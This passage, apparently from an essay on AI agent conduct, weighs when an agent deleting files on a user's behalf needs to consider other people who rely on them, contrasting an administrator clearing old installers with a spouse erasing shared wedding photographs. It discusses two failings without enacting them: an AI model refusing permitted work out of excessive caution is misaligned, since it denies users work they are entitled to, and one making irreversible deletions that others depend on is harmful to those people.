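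This reasoning could justify far too much caution if an agent applied it to every file in which somebody else has an interest. Groll notes that few actions concern only the person who performs them, and even the user's lease matters to a landlord. A reasonable agent would ask whether other people rely on this particular copy and whether they could get it back. It should also respect the authority the user already has. A team's administrator can clear out last year's installers without asking every colleague, but one spouse probably shouldn't let an agent permanently delete the wedding photographs without asking the other.
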